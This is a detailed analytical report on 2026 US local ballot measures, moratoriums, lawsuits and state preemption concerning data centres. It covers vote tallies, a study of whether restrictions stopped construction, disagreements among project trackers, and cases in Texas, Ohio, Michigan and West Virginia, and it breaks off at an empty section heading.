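Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, counted 47 local measures related to data centres that voters had decided by 13 November 2026. Voters favoured restriction in 46 of them, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

Forty-one of those votes took place on 3 November, and *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts them by type. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have permitted or endorsed data centres. The one exception to this pattern was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for large developments.

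Four of the year's votes show how much the questions differed:

| Place and date | What a "yes" vote meant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin, 7 April | Voters must approve tax increment districts above $10 million | 2,710 yes, 1,371 no |
| Monterey Park, California, 2 June | The city's land-use plan prohibits data centres | More than 86 percent yes in early counts |
| Harwood, North Dakota, 3 November | Large developments need an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings | 105 yes, 325 no |
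| Clarksville, Arkansas, 1 December (two measures) | The city may issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre project | Both approved |

Monterey Park's vote is the clearest of these. Opponents organised in 2025 against a plan to replace an office building with a data centre of about 250,000 square feet, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC* (2026). The Real Deal's *Data center developers ousted from Monterey Park as voters approve permanent ban* (2026) reported that voters banned all data centres in the city and that only another citywide vote can lift the ban.

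Port Washington's measure concerned tax increment districts, which let a city pay for roads and pipes out of the extra property tax that a development will later bring in. A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, collected the signatures to put the measure on the ballot, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). It did not mention data centres, and cities use tax increment districts for many kinds of project, so someone could have voted for it because they disliked public subsidies in general.

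Harwood's measure was also about more than data centres. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reported that the mayor, Blake Hankey, thought the new requirements would affect other businesses and cost too much for a city of Harwood's size. A supporter, Mike Swartz, said residents had been "blindsided" by how quickly an earlier data centre had gone ahead. The measure would not have affected that project, for which the council had already rezoned 320 acres. The result should not be read as a vote in favour of data centres, and by the same reasoning Port Washington's result is only weak evidence of opposition to them.

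Many more people took part in these votes than in a typical hearing. Harwood's 430 votes equal more than half of its roughly 800 residents, and the 4,081 votes in Port Washington, at an ordinary spring election, equal about a third of its population. But a low-turnout election could repeat some of the bias of a hearing, because people who vote in local elections were also overrepresented among those who spoke at Massachusetts housing meetings. Most of the 2026 measures shared a ballot with the midterm elections, which should have reduced this problem.

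### Why the counts differ

Ballotpedia's 41 measures on 3 November were in ten states, whereas *Data Center Constructions in the United States* covers 42 questions in eight states, all of which went for restriction. The study includes only questions specifically about data centres, which would rule out Harwood's. It probably also leaves out one in Janesville, Wisconsin, since excluding both would explain the difference of two states. The Janesville measure requires voter approval for any project above $450 million on the site of a former General Motors plant. Its campaign, No Janesville Data Center, aimed to stop an $8 billion campus, according to Ballotpedia (2026), but the rule would apply equally to a factory.

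Both counts include 13 defeats for development, so the study must include about three restrictions that Ballotpedia left out or classified differently. Another tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes voter-approval rules meant to stop a data centre, which would return Janesville to the count. Depending on the rule used, the industry's side lost every contest or won one, but the overall pattern is the same.

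Support for the restrictive side ranged from 60.1 to 88.3 percent across the study's 42 questions, with a median of 77.2 percent. Of the 38 places in the study with matching presidential results, 29 had voted for Trump in 2024. In Trenton, Ohio, where the vote has since led to a lawsuit, Trump won 77 percent of the two-party vote and 79.7 percent of voters chose restriction. In Granville, also in Ohio, Kamala Harris won 64.7 percent and 82.4 percent chose restriction.

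### The December votes

Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved both ordinances to finance a $6.6 billion data centre project (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city council had authorised the bonds in July, and residents then forced a vote by gathering 425 signatures against each ordinance. The ordinances also allowed the city to lease the project to the companies involved and to accept an agreed payment in place of property tax.

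If Ballotpedia counts both as favouring data centres, its total will become 46 out of 49 for restriction. Clarksville is a better result for the industry than Harwood, because voters endorsed an actual project. But builders were already at work on the site, and the vote was about the financing, not whether the data centre should exist. Some voters may have thought a "no" would lose the town money without getting rid of the building.

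Two more places had yet to vote as of 5 December. Hollis, Maine, was due to decide on 8 December whether to halt data centres of 2,500 square feet or more for 180 days. In November, its select board had lowered that threshold from 25,000 square feet. Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote on 15 December on banning data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more, after Stark Power proposed one there.

### How questions reach the ballot

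The places that voted were not a random sample, because a town where most people are content with a data centre is unlikely to hold a vote on it. According to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), more than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives, which need someone angry enough to organise a petition and enough neighbours to sign it. In Joplin, Missouri, the question never reached voters because opponents submitted only about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

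Which communities get to vote also depends on the law. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 41 measures on 3 November, 21 of them in Ohio. The national total therefore partly reflects how practical campaigners in one state found it to get questions onto the ballot.

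A council can also avoid a referendum by repealing the law that opponents want to overturn. In Mason, Michigan, opponents thought a new city ordinance on data centres was too weak and petitioned for a referendum to overturn it. The council repealed it itself, by 4 votes to 2. The mayor, Russell Whipple, said that waiting for the vote would have left the city unable to act for five months. The case also shows a limit of referendums, since people who wanted stricter rules could only ask voters to strike down the existing ones.

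Polls help check for this selection. The median vote for restriction in November was about 77 percent. In the national polls that found a majority against a local data centre, 61 to 71 percent were opposed. Voters and poll respondents answered different questions, but the gap is about what one would expect if the places that voted were more hostile than average. In Ohio, an October statewide poll by Bowling Green State University found 71 percent in favour of a temporary ban on new data centres. So the ballot results probably overstate opposition in a typical town, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a vocal few are blocking projects most of their neighbours want.

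Some of the new rules will make votes routine. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The rule applies to factories as well as data centres, like the effects-based zoning described earlier. The voters' power to refuse gives a developer a reason to bargain, but they can't amend a proposal on the ballot, so most of the bargaining would have to happen before the vote, between the developer and officials or organised groups.

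### People without a vote

A local majority, however large, doesn't show what people outside the boundary want. This part of the housing criticism applies fully to data centres. The people who would live in a new block of flats often can't vote in the town because they don't live there yet, and most of the people who would use a data centre will never live in the town where it is built.

Outsiders would not necessarily vote to overrule the town. Of the 52 percent in Clark and colleagues' survey who supported some kind of ban, about two-thirds supported a national one, so they were not simply trying to send data centres somewhere else. The other third supported a ban in their state or county but opposed or were unsure about a national one, which is closer to what critics call NIMBYism.

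A wider electorate can reverse a local result, as in the French vote on the airport near Nantes. The 2026 measures were all local, so they do not show how a whole region, or everyone who shares a utility's power lines, would have voted on the same data centre.

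## What happens to projects when communities resist

Data centres sometimes go ahead despite a vote or moratorium against them. Fortune (2026) reported that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after a vote against it. Elsewhere, developers have given up before officials voted. Several groups now count how often resistance succeeds, but they count different things. One study has compared projects that faced local restrictions with those that did not.

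### Matching projects with restrictions

That study, *Data Center Constructions in the United States* by Jason Miklian of the University of Oslo, also counted November's ballot questions. Miklian listed 2,191 American projects from four public sources, including federal air-permit records, and treated the phases of one campus as a single project. He took 603 local restrictions from an existing inventory of moratoriums. Local governments in 445 counties adopted these restrictions between January 2017 and October 2026, including 534 in 2026.

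Miklian matched the two lists by county. If a city paused data centres, he counted every project in its county as facing a restriction, even though the pause applied only inside the city limits. This matters because cities adopted more of the restrictions in his main comparison than counties did.

More than half of the restricting counties, 256 of the 445, had no recorded project when they first acted. Some of them may have had a project that was still secret, so the true share is probably a little lower. Johnson County, Iowa, adopted a one-year moratorium in 2025, although one of its supervisors said in Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* that developers had shown hardly any interest in the area. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) described the same pattern across the country. Still, 27 percent of counties with a recorded project adopted a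 restriction, compared with 10 percent of the rest.

Counties that adopted restrictions after an announcement usually did so soon. Thirty-three adopted their first restriction in the month of the announcement or the five months after it, and only nine did so in the following six months.

Local news helped residents find out about projects in time. By the month a project first appeared in the records, journalists had covered it in 60 percent of counties with at least three local outlets and in 40 percent of counties with fewer. But coverage did not clearly lead to restrictions. In the next five months, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted one, compared with 10 of 82 without it. Miklian examined whether restrictions spread between neighbouring counties where the same opposition group was active. He describes a strong spillover in his summary, but the estimate is based on five cases and could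 be due to chance.

### Why 16 percent against 47 percent misleads

To see whether restrictions stop construction, Miklian used the 898 projects whose county and announcement month he knew. For 110 of them, the county had adopted a restriction within about six months of the announcement. By October 2026, builders had started work on 18 of those 110 projects, or 16 percent. They had started 370 of the other 788, or 47 percent.

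Differences in when projects were announced probably explain most of this 31-point gap. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so they had at most ten months to break ground on those. In an invented example, builders have started 60 percent of projects from 2024 and 10 percent of projects from 2026, whether or not a council restricts them. If 80 percent of restricted projects but only 30 percent of unrestricted ones date from 2026, builders will have started 20 percent of the restricted projects and 45 percent of the unrestricted ones. The restrictions would appear to have cut construction starts by more than half, even though they had no effect.

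Miklian therefore compared projects from the same month and adjusted for their size, which reduced the gap to 7.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2.0 points more, so early restrictions may have prevented a good deal of construction or none. Miklian describes early restrictions in the introduction as the most likely to halt a project, but this result is too uncertain to support that claim.

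The cancellations are also hard to interpret. Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects by October 2026. The restriction came before the cancellation in eight cases, in the same month in six, and afterwards in ten, so it cannot have caused those last ten cancellations. Residents may still have caused both the cancellation and the restriction, by driving one developer away and then persuading the council to keep out the next.

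The data could also hide a real effect, because counting projects that a rule never covered makes restrictions look weaker than they are. In March 2026 the city council in Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centres of 20 megawatts or more for 180 days, but let two projects already in permitting continue under the old rules. Independence, Missouri, exempted a project by the company Nebius that was already under review, but Miklian's method counts it as restricted. Without the Nebius project, the gap grows slightly, to 8.8 points, and its interval still includes zero.

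Following the projects for longer would help, since only 15 of the restricted ones had a full year of records. Checking whether each ordinance covered the project in question would also help.

### Fewer starts where nobody had recorded a protest

Miklian expected restrictions to stop the most projects where residents had organised beforehand. He found the reverse:

| Before the county's first restriction | Projects | Started | Adjusted difference from the other 788 |
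|---|---|---|---|
| Protest or other opposition recorded | 71 | 17 (24 percent) | 1.4 points fewer |
| No opposition recorded | 39 | 1 (3 percent) | 20.2 points fewer |

The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 6.7 to 31.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but this does not mean that protest backfires. Miklian suggests that a permit application often gives residents something definite to organise against, but also exempts the project from a moratorium that covers only new applications. If so, protests tend to appear where a project is already well advanced, while a council that acts before anyone protests is more likely to be dealing with a project that has no application on file.

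A council that restricts data centres without public pressure probably has a majority that does not want them, while one that gives in to pressure may pass a milder rule and exempt the project that residents were trying to stop.

Some of the pattern may come from gaps in the records. The counties with no recorded opposition tended to have fewer local news outlets, so protests there may have gone unreported. Residents also have little time to protest when a developer drops a project within weeks. The records of opposition are unreliable, so the pattern is weak evidence of whether protesting works. When AI models checked 100 entries from one tracker against their sources, they found full support for the named group in only seven and partial support in ten.

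### What counts as blocked, delayed or cancelled

The best-known totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs, and from Heatmap, a news and data company, but the two measure different things.

Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counts a project as blocked if officials refuse it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if a lawsuit, a longer review or strong opposition disrupts its timetable while the developer keeps seeking approval. Up to March 2025, Data Center Watch counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. Heatmap's main count, which covers only cancellations it attributes to local opposition, rose from two in 2023 to six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025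 as Locals Fight Back*.

The number of projects counted depends heavily on the definition used. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, while Heatmap counted 20 cancellations in the same quarter. By late February, Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) had identified only four cancellations, plus four projects that were unlikely to go ahead.

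The totals have not risen steadily. Data Center Watch's figure fell to 45 projects and $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that another tracker, Relae, counted 16 projects stopped in the third quarter and found that cancellations had doubled. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion.

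Two published success rates for local opposition cover only projects that people fought. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* reports that 66 percent of the protested projects it tracked were blocked or delayed that quarter. Heatmap's review suggested that developers eventually cancel about 40 percent of projects that face sustained opposition. The share of all projects cancelled is much smaller. Heatmap counted 770 planned projects at the end of 2025, at least 99 of them contested, and that year's 25 cancellations were equal to about 3 percent of the planned total. Projects that attract sustained opposition may also be unusually large or close to homes, so a campaign against a more typical data centre would not necessarily do as well.

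### Why the dollar totals overstate what opposition did

Data Center Watch includes the full announced value of a delayed project in its totals, however short the delay. It includes all $3 billion for a project in Powhatan County, Virginia, that planners deferred in July 2024 and the county approved in October. A project in Santa Clara, California, was delayed by five months, while a new highway spends years in review.

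A few projects also dominate the figures. Tract's plan for a $14 billion campus near Buckeye, Arizona, made up nearly 80 percent of the value that Data Center Watch first listed as blocked. Tract withdrew the plan in spring 2024 and announced a similar project in the Buckeye area that August. Because the tracker counts a new proposal on a nearby site as a separate project, the original $14 billion was still listed as blocked.

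Many projects would have run late or failed even without opposition. Data Center Watch warns that blaming local resistance alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", and lists power supply, incentives and the wider market among the other causes. More than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The research firm Sightline Climate expected delays for 30 to 50 percent of the 140 due in 2026. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as causes alongside opposition. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, told Heatmap that he expected only about 10 percent of the projects then under way ever to be finished. If he is even roughly right, residents will often get credit for stopping projects that were unlikely to be built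 anyway.

Even a clear defeat can have several causes. The $24.7 billion Digital Gateway was the largest delayed project on the first list. It faced strong opposition, but Bloomberg's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) traces its troubles to the county's faulty newspaper notices.

The trackers also disagree about the dollar totals. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives the 2025 total as $152 billion in one place and $156 billion in another. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the value of projects cancelled in 2026 at more than $260 billion by early October. Johnson gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, presumably a slip for $271 billion. If so, Heatmap's total for nine months is almost as large as Relae's for nearly three years.

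Some errors instead cause tallies to understate the effect of resistance. Developers often keep a project's cost secret, and a project with no disclosed value adds nothing to the total. A count of cancellations also misses projects that shrink because of resistance. In Box Elder County, Utah, residents paid $15 each to object formally to a transfer of water to the huge project there, and the developer later cut its plans by half, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). Tallies also omit companies that avoid a hostile county from the start.

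The industry is still growing quickly. Industrial Info Resources counts 2,441 American data centres due to start construction between 2026 and 2028, worth $2.48 trillion. Heatmap's $260 billion is about a tenth of that, although the two lists cover different projects. Capacity under construction in the main North American markets reached a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, up about 25 percent in a year, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, which reports figures from the property company CBRE. Construction might have grown faster without the opposition.

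### Where refused projects go

Business groups say that a refused data centre moves elsewhere. In Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*, Professor Daniel Aldrich, who studies disputes over unpopular facilities, says that developers facing organised resistance "don't stop building: They relocate." He may be right, but the page gives no figures, and no public dataset seems to track refused projects to their next site. Miklian recommends a study that would track them but did not attempt one.

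The evidence so far comes from a handful of cases, and in most of them the developer stayed nearby. Tract remained in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support. In Henrico County, Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a plan for up to 195,000 square feet and three months later proposed a single-storey building of 65,000 square feet on the same property. The smaller building was a better project for residents and farther from homes, but its part of the site needed no rezoning, so residents could no longer influence the project through a rezoning vote.

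Moving a project to the next town does not always work. Provident Realty Advisors withdrew a $1.3 billion proposal in Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024. It met strong opposition in neighbouring Burns Harbor that summer and withdrew its petition there in October. Established data centre areas are also refusing more projects. Prince William County turned down another very large project near the Digital Gateway just after the Gateway's last developer gave up, according to E&E News' *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia's data center capital*.

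Some developers withdraw so that they can apply again in the same place. Google pulled out of a project in Franklin Township, Indiana, minutes before the deciding vote, according to *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study for the carbon management firm Carbon Direct. A refusal would have made Google wait a year to reapply, but after withdrawing it could do so in three months. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, officials voted 5–2 not to let the developer Balico withdraw its application, then refused the rezoning 6–1.

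How far a project can move depends on what drew it to the site. In Montour County, Pennsylvania, officials refused to rezone land for Amazon data centres beside Talen's gas-fired power plant. *Local regulators deny rezoning request for Pennsylvania data center development* (The Star, 2026) predicted that the companies would either try harder in the county or look for an alternative. *Nobles County Rejects $4bn Data Center Proposal* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported that the developer of a $4 billion project in Nobles County, Minnesota, had to look elsewhere after commissioners voted it down in April 2026.

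These cases may give a misleading impression of how far developers move projects after a refusal. A local reporter will notice when a developer reappears in the next town, but may never connect a refusal in Minnesota with an application in Texas under another company's name. Developers also pursue several sites at once, so a campus that appears elsewhere after a refusal might have been built there anyway.

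### Who lives near the projects that stopped

One worry is that refused projects end up in poorer or less organised places. Gutierrez examined part of this concern using 46 projects in 20 states that opposition had stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. He compared the neighbourhoods within three miles of each project with all others in the country.

The places that resisted successfully were fairly average, with a median household income of about $82,000, against roughly $77,000 nationally. Gutierrez also compared them with a threshold that EPA uses to flag possible environmental injustice, the top fifth of neighbourhoods on a given measure. Only four of the 46 places reached it for their share of people of colour, and only two for their share of low-income residents. He concluded that almost none of the recorded successes came from the communities most exposed to pollution.

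If the 46 sites had been a random sample of neighbourhoods, about nine would have passed the threshold on each measure. But data centre developers often want large plots on the edge of a metropolitan area, where residents may be whiter and better off than average. Gutierrez also used the typical neighbourhood within three miles of each site, which makes extreme scores less common. He didn't have the same figures for projects that went ahead, so he couldn't show that poorer places lose more often. His list included only well-documented cases, so it may leave out victories in places with little local press.

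Poorer communities can win, as one did in Pittsylvania County. The area around the proposed site has a larger share of low-income residents than 86 percent of American neighbourhoods. But opponents had help from a national legal group, regional conservation groups and Harvard researchers, which many poor communities would struggle to get.

Research on other facilities gives some reason to worry that projects refused in one place will end up in poorer or less white communities. Paul Mohai and Robin Saha found in 2015 that American companies had disproportionately placed hazardous waste facilities in neighbourhoods that were already poorer and less white. Leah Stokes and colleagues found in 2023 that wind farms were more likely to face opposition in whiter communities. Neither result shows what happens to a data centre after a refusal.

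Places without the legal power to refuse data centres, such as much of rural Texas, may attract relocated projects as much as poor places do. Heatmap recorded no cancellations in Texas in 2025, and the state leads the country in planned investment by the largest data centre companies, according to Industrial Info Resources. Cheap land and plentiful gas could explain that lead even if no projects relocated there. Texas cities can also still refuse projects, as San Marcos did with a $1.5 billion proposal in February 2026. To tell whether projects relocated, researchers would need to know where each developer had applied for electricity before and after a refusal, but utilities often keep those applications confidential.

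## Who can overrule a local decision

San Marcos could refuse a proposed $1.5 billion data centre because Texas lets cities zone land. American towns and counties have only the powers their state gives them, and the state can take those powers back. The legislature can therefore override a town that refuses a data centre. A developer can also ask a court to overturn a refusal, and towns have no authority over some federal land.

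### Dillon's Rule and home rule

About 31 states apply some form of *Dillon's Rule*, which lets a local government do only what the state has authorised, expressly or by necessary implication. Courts resolve doubts against the local government. Under *home rule*, a local government may act unless the state has forbidden it. Many states mix the two. Michigan gives its cities home rule but holds its townships to Dillon's Rule, so a city and the township next door may need different legal grounds for the same moratorium.

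These rules help explain where moratoriums appear. In *Moratorium Nation*, Bommarito (2026) found at least 222 communities in 30 states that had paused data centres, renewable energy or battery storage by April 2026. None were in Virginia, despite intense pressure from developers there. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that Fairfax County could not freeze development applications, because no statute gave it that power. Loudoun County concluded that it could not pause data centres either, so it took the slower route of ending by-right approval. Pennsylvania also prohibits local moratoriums.

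### West Virginia's 2025 law

West Virginia's House Bill 2014 forbids counties and cities from limiting large data centres "in any way", including through zoning, permits or licences. *Capital control* (Aton and Tomich, 2026) reports that legislators declared that they meant to "occupy the whole field" of regulating these data centres and the power plants on their sites. State-certified projects are exempt from local zoning and noise rules and need no local building permit, but they must meet the state building code. The Regulatory Review notes that the legislature justified the law partly by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks.

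The law is in force and seems to attract developers. Fundamental Data plans a 500-acre campus with its own gas plant in Tucker County. It named the lack of local zoning and permitting as a major reason for choosing the state, along with gas and transmission lines. Tucker United, a residents' group, fears that badly placed data centres will ruin local tourism, which it values at $90 million.

Tucker County's residents can still comment on state environmental permits, but the law doesn't appear to require anyone in state government to decide whether a campus is in the right place. As passed in 2025, the law also leaves the host county only 30 percent of the property tax from a certified data centre and puts half towards cutting the state's income tax.

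New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill in May 2026, according to Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*.

### State decisions on power plants and solar farms

Politicians of both parties override local governments on energy. More than half the states forbid cities from banning natural gas in buildings, and about half a dozen states under Democratic governors have limited local power to block wind or solar projects. When states take over decisions about where to put power plants, though, they usually replace the local hearing with another hearing.

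In Ohio, power plants of 50 megawatts or more are exempt from local zoning, and companies apply to the Ohio Power Siting Board to build them. The company holds a public meeting, and the board's staff publish a study of the plant's effects. The board then takes comments at a hearing near the site. Local governments and neighbours can also ask to join a separate hearing, where they may call witnesses and question the company's experts. If they lose, they can appeal to the Ohio Supreme Court. The same procedure covers a large gas plant built for one data centre, so an Ohio township might be able to refuse the data centre but not its power plant.

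Ohio gives counties more power over large wind and solar farms than over a gas plant beside a data centre. Since 2021 a county has been able to ban these farms from its unincorporated areas, and two local representatives can vote on such projects when they come before the state's power siting board.

Michigan moved in the opposite direction in 2023, after a growing number of townships had effectively banned wind and solar farms. A township still makes the first decision on a large project if its rules are no stricter than the state's. If its rules are stricter, or it refuses a project that complies, the developer can apply to the state's Public Service Commission for approval. The developer must hold a public meeting in the township and contribute to the township's costs in the state case. If the commission approves the project, the developer pays the township $2,000 for each megawatt.

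Many townships still see this as a loss of control. Robert Thall, general counsel of the Michigan Townships Association, told Aton and Tomich that he had "never seen anything that blows a hole in zoning so much", and pointed to solar projects of 8,000 acres. Republicans tried to repeal the law in 2025, but the state Senate blocked them. Nearly 80 townships have challenged how the commission applies it, and the Michigan Court of Appeals was still considering their case in April 2026.

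West Virginia could have kept as much local process for data centres as Michigan kept for solar farms. Michigan's townships know which standards they must accept, and a state body hears both sides if they refuse. Michigan's argument for overruling townships is also easier to check, because the state has a clean electricity target and needs somewhere to generate that electricity, whereas West Virginia's aim of attracting an industry does not require any particular number of sites.

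### Hood County and the limits of county power in Texas

Texas has no law like West Virginia's, but its counties have very little authority to stop a developer anyway. Martinez, Tauber and colleagues (2026), in *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county*, counted at least 248 planned data centres in the state, nearly half of them in unincorporated areas.

Hill County, apparently the first Texas county to pass a data centre moratorium, rescinded it in June 2026 after a developer sued for $100 million. The county replaced it with a checklist of requirements for developers, according to *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026).

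Hood County never adopted a moratorium. Its commissioners rejected a six-month pause in February, after the county attorney revealed the state senator's warning eight hours into the meeting, The Texas Tribune reported. When they returned to the idea later that month, they decided to ask Attorney General Ken Paxton whether a county may adopt a moratorium (KERA News, 2026). He had not answered by 11 August, when *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (Love, 2026) reported on the industry's donations to his US Senate campaign.

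An earlier opinion suggests what the answer might be. In 2023, Franklin County asked the attorney general's office about a moratorium on solar farms, although its own attorney had advised that the commissioners had no authority to impose one (Office of the Attorney General of Texas, *Opinion No. AC-0003*, 2023). The office replied that Texas law gives counties no specific power to ban solar farms, and that their powers over roads and public health probably would not allow a ban either. A lawyer for residents pointed out in The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023) that such opinions aren't binding. Hood County may also have a better case than Franklin County did. State Representative Shelby Slawson argues that a 1999 law gives it some authority over development, according to Texas Scorecard's *Lawmakers Respond to Hood County Data Center Controversy*.

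The companies behind two proposed data centres sued Hood County, arguing that their concept plans counted as approved because the county had missed its deadlines. A judge dismissed the case in July (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*), so the county could continue its review. The developers have appealed. Texas Policy Research, a group that favours limited government, argues in *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* that the ruling mainly settled procedural questions and did not broadly expand county power.

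### San Marcos's ban

On 16 June 2026 San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centres, when its council voted 4–3 to bar them from every zoning district. The city is one of 352 in Texas with home rule. It had no data centre proposals within its limits at the time, but developers had proposed at least two in the unincorporated county around it. The ban doesn't apply to those, and the county could pass only a resolution with no legal force.

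Paul Bettencourt, the state senator who had warned Hood County, said he planned to challenge San Marcos's ban on data centres, according to *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control* (Ma, 2026). He relies on a 2025 state law that restricts indefinite moratoriums by cities and a 2023 law, which Texans call the Death Star law, that stops cities from adopting rules that contradict state law. The first argument looks weaker, because San Marcos permanently changed its zoning code instead of pausing applications. The second depends on whether a court finds a state law that the ban contradicts. No court seems to have ruled on the ban yet.

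The Texas legislature could change the position of both cities and counties when it meets in January 2027. Texas Policy Research warns of a "patchwork" of local rules and wants legislators to clarify existing law before they create new powers. State Senator Charles Perry, a Republican, filed Senate Bill 338 in November with 15 joint authors from both parties. The bill would let the state's Public Utility Commission set standards for noise, light and buffer zones. A data centre would have to comply before it could connect to the grid, according to the Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026).

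Perry's bill would protect people in unzoned counties in ways that county commissioners can't. Residents would probably comment on the standards once, when the commission drafted them, and would still have no vote on a particular campus.

### Vested rights in Trenton, Ohio

Even a city with clear authority can act too late to stop a developer that already has a vested right. In some states, developers gain that protection on the day they apply. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted new zoning rules for data centres in October 2026, but the planning commission had to review one proposal under the old rules because the developers had applied before the change. The commission approved it 5–0 on 12 November.

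In a larger dispute, Trenton changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres in an industrial district, and in December it issued a zoning certificate for a 250-megawatt project by the property developer Prologis. A neighbour appealed against the site plan in April 2026 and lost in June, while the city kept issuing permits. On 3 November voters amended the city charter to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, a tenth of the project's planned demand.

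Six days later, lawyers for residents demanded that the city revoke the certificate. Prologis sued Trenton in federal court on 12 November. The company argues that the amendment is unconstitutional and can't lawfully apply to a project on which it has already spent more than $42 million, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). In mid-November the city said it would defend the case, and it was still considering the residents' demand.

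On these facts, Prologis has a strong case. Ohio's Supreme Court held in *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960) that an owner who had applied for a permit under the existing rules was entitled to it despite a later zoning change. Prologis had its certificate almost a year before the vote. The residents' best argument may be that the city approved the project unlawfully, since an invalid permit normally gives its holder no vested right. If Prologis wins, the 25-megawatt cap would probably still apply to the next developer.

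### Saline Township's settlement

A developer with no permit can also sue over the refusal. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, refused to rezone about 575 acres for a data centre. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued within days. They relied partly on Michigan's rule against *exclusionary zoning*, which generally prevents a township from banning a type of land use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it.

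The township settled in October, so construction could start soon after the vote against the project. A court order allowed the project with limits on its noise and water use, and the developer agreed to pay about $14 million towards fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes.

The refusal got the township better terms, as supporters of a local veto would predict. But a township of roughly 2,000 people was bargaining with a company that could afford a much longer lawsuit. The settlement also took the place of a new rezoning process, so neighbours who had spoken at the first hearings had no vote on its terms. Mural notes that developers have brought a similar suit against Chatham County, North Carolina.

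Pennsylvania's rule on exclusionary zoning is stricter. A municipality there must normally allow every lawful use somewhere in its territory, unless it has planned jointly with its neighbours. A township that bans data centres everywhere therefore risks a lawsuit. Setting aside a reasonable district for them puts it in a better position to refuse them elsewhere.

### Drafting faults in moratoriums

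A moratorium is easier to defend than a permanent ban if the local government uses the time to write new rules. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Courts instead weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and whether the rule is a general planning measure or targets one project. The Court added that moratoriums of more than a year deserve "special skepticism". The median moratorium in Bommarito's data lasts 365 days.

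Bommarito analysed the texts of 348 moratoriums, including many on solar farms, wind farms and batteries, and found that important provisions were often missing.

| Missing from the text | Share of texts | Why it matters in court |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed findings about local conditions | About 80 percent | The judge has little evidence that the pause had a proper purpose |
| Any exemptions | 77 percent | A developer that already has permits may claim compensation |
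| An explanation of what existing rules fail to cover | 60 percent | It is harder to show why the government needed a pause |
| A definition of the use it stops | 59 percent | Nobody can be sure whether a Bitcoin mine or an office server room counts |
| A stated intention to study the issue | 36 percent | The pause looks like a ban |

Local officials can also lose in court over procedure. A South Carolina court struck down a moratorium because the council had adopted it by a simple motion, while Georgia's Supreme Court has held that a temporary moratorium need not be an ordinance. Errors in public notice matter for moratoriums too, as they did for the Digital Gateway. Minnesota's courts expect a town to carry out its promised study promptly. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day pause on data centres in July 2025 and has extended it several times. The extensions make it easier for a developer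 to argue that the pause has become a ban.

The percentages show how many moratoriums are open to legal challenge, not how many would fail. A badly drafted moratorium remains in force until someone sues, and a six-month pause may expire before a judge rules. But Hill County gave up its moratorium before any judgment, so the threat of damages can be enough to end one.

### Building on federal land

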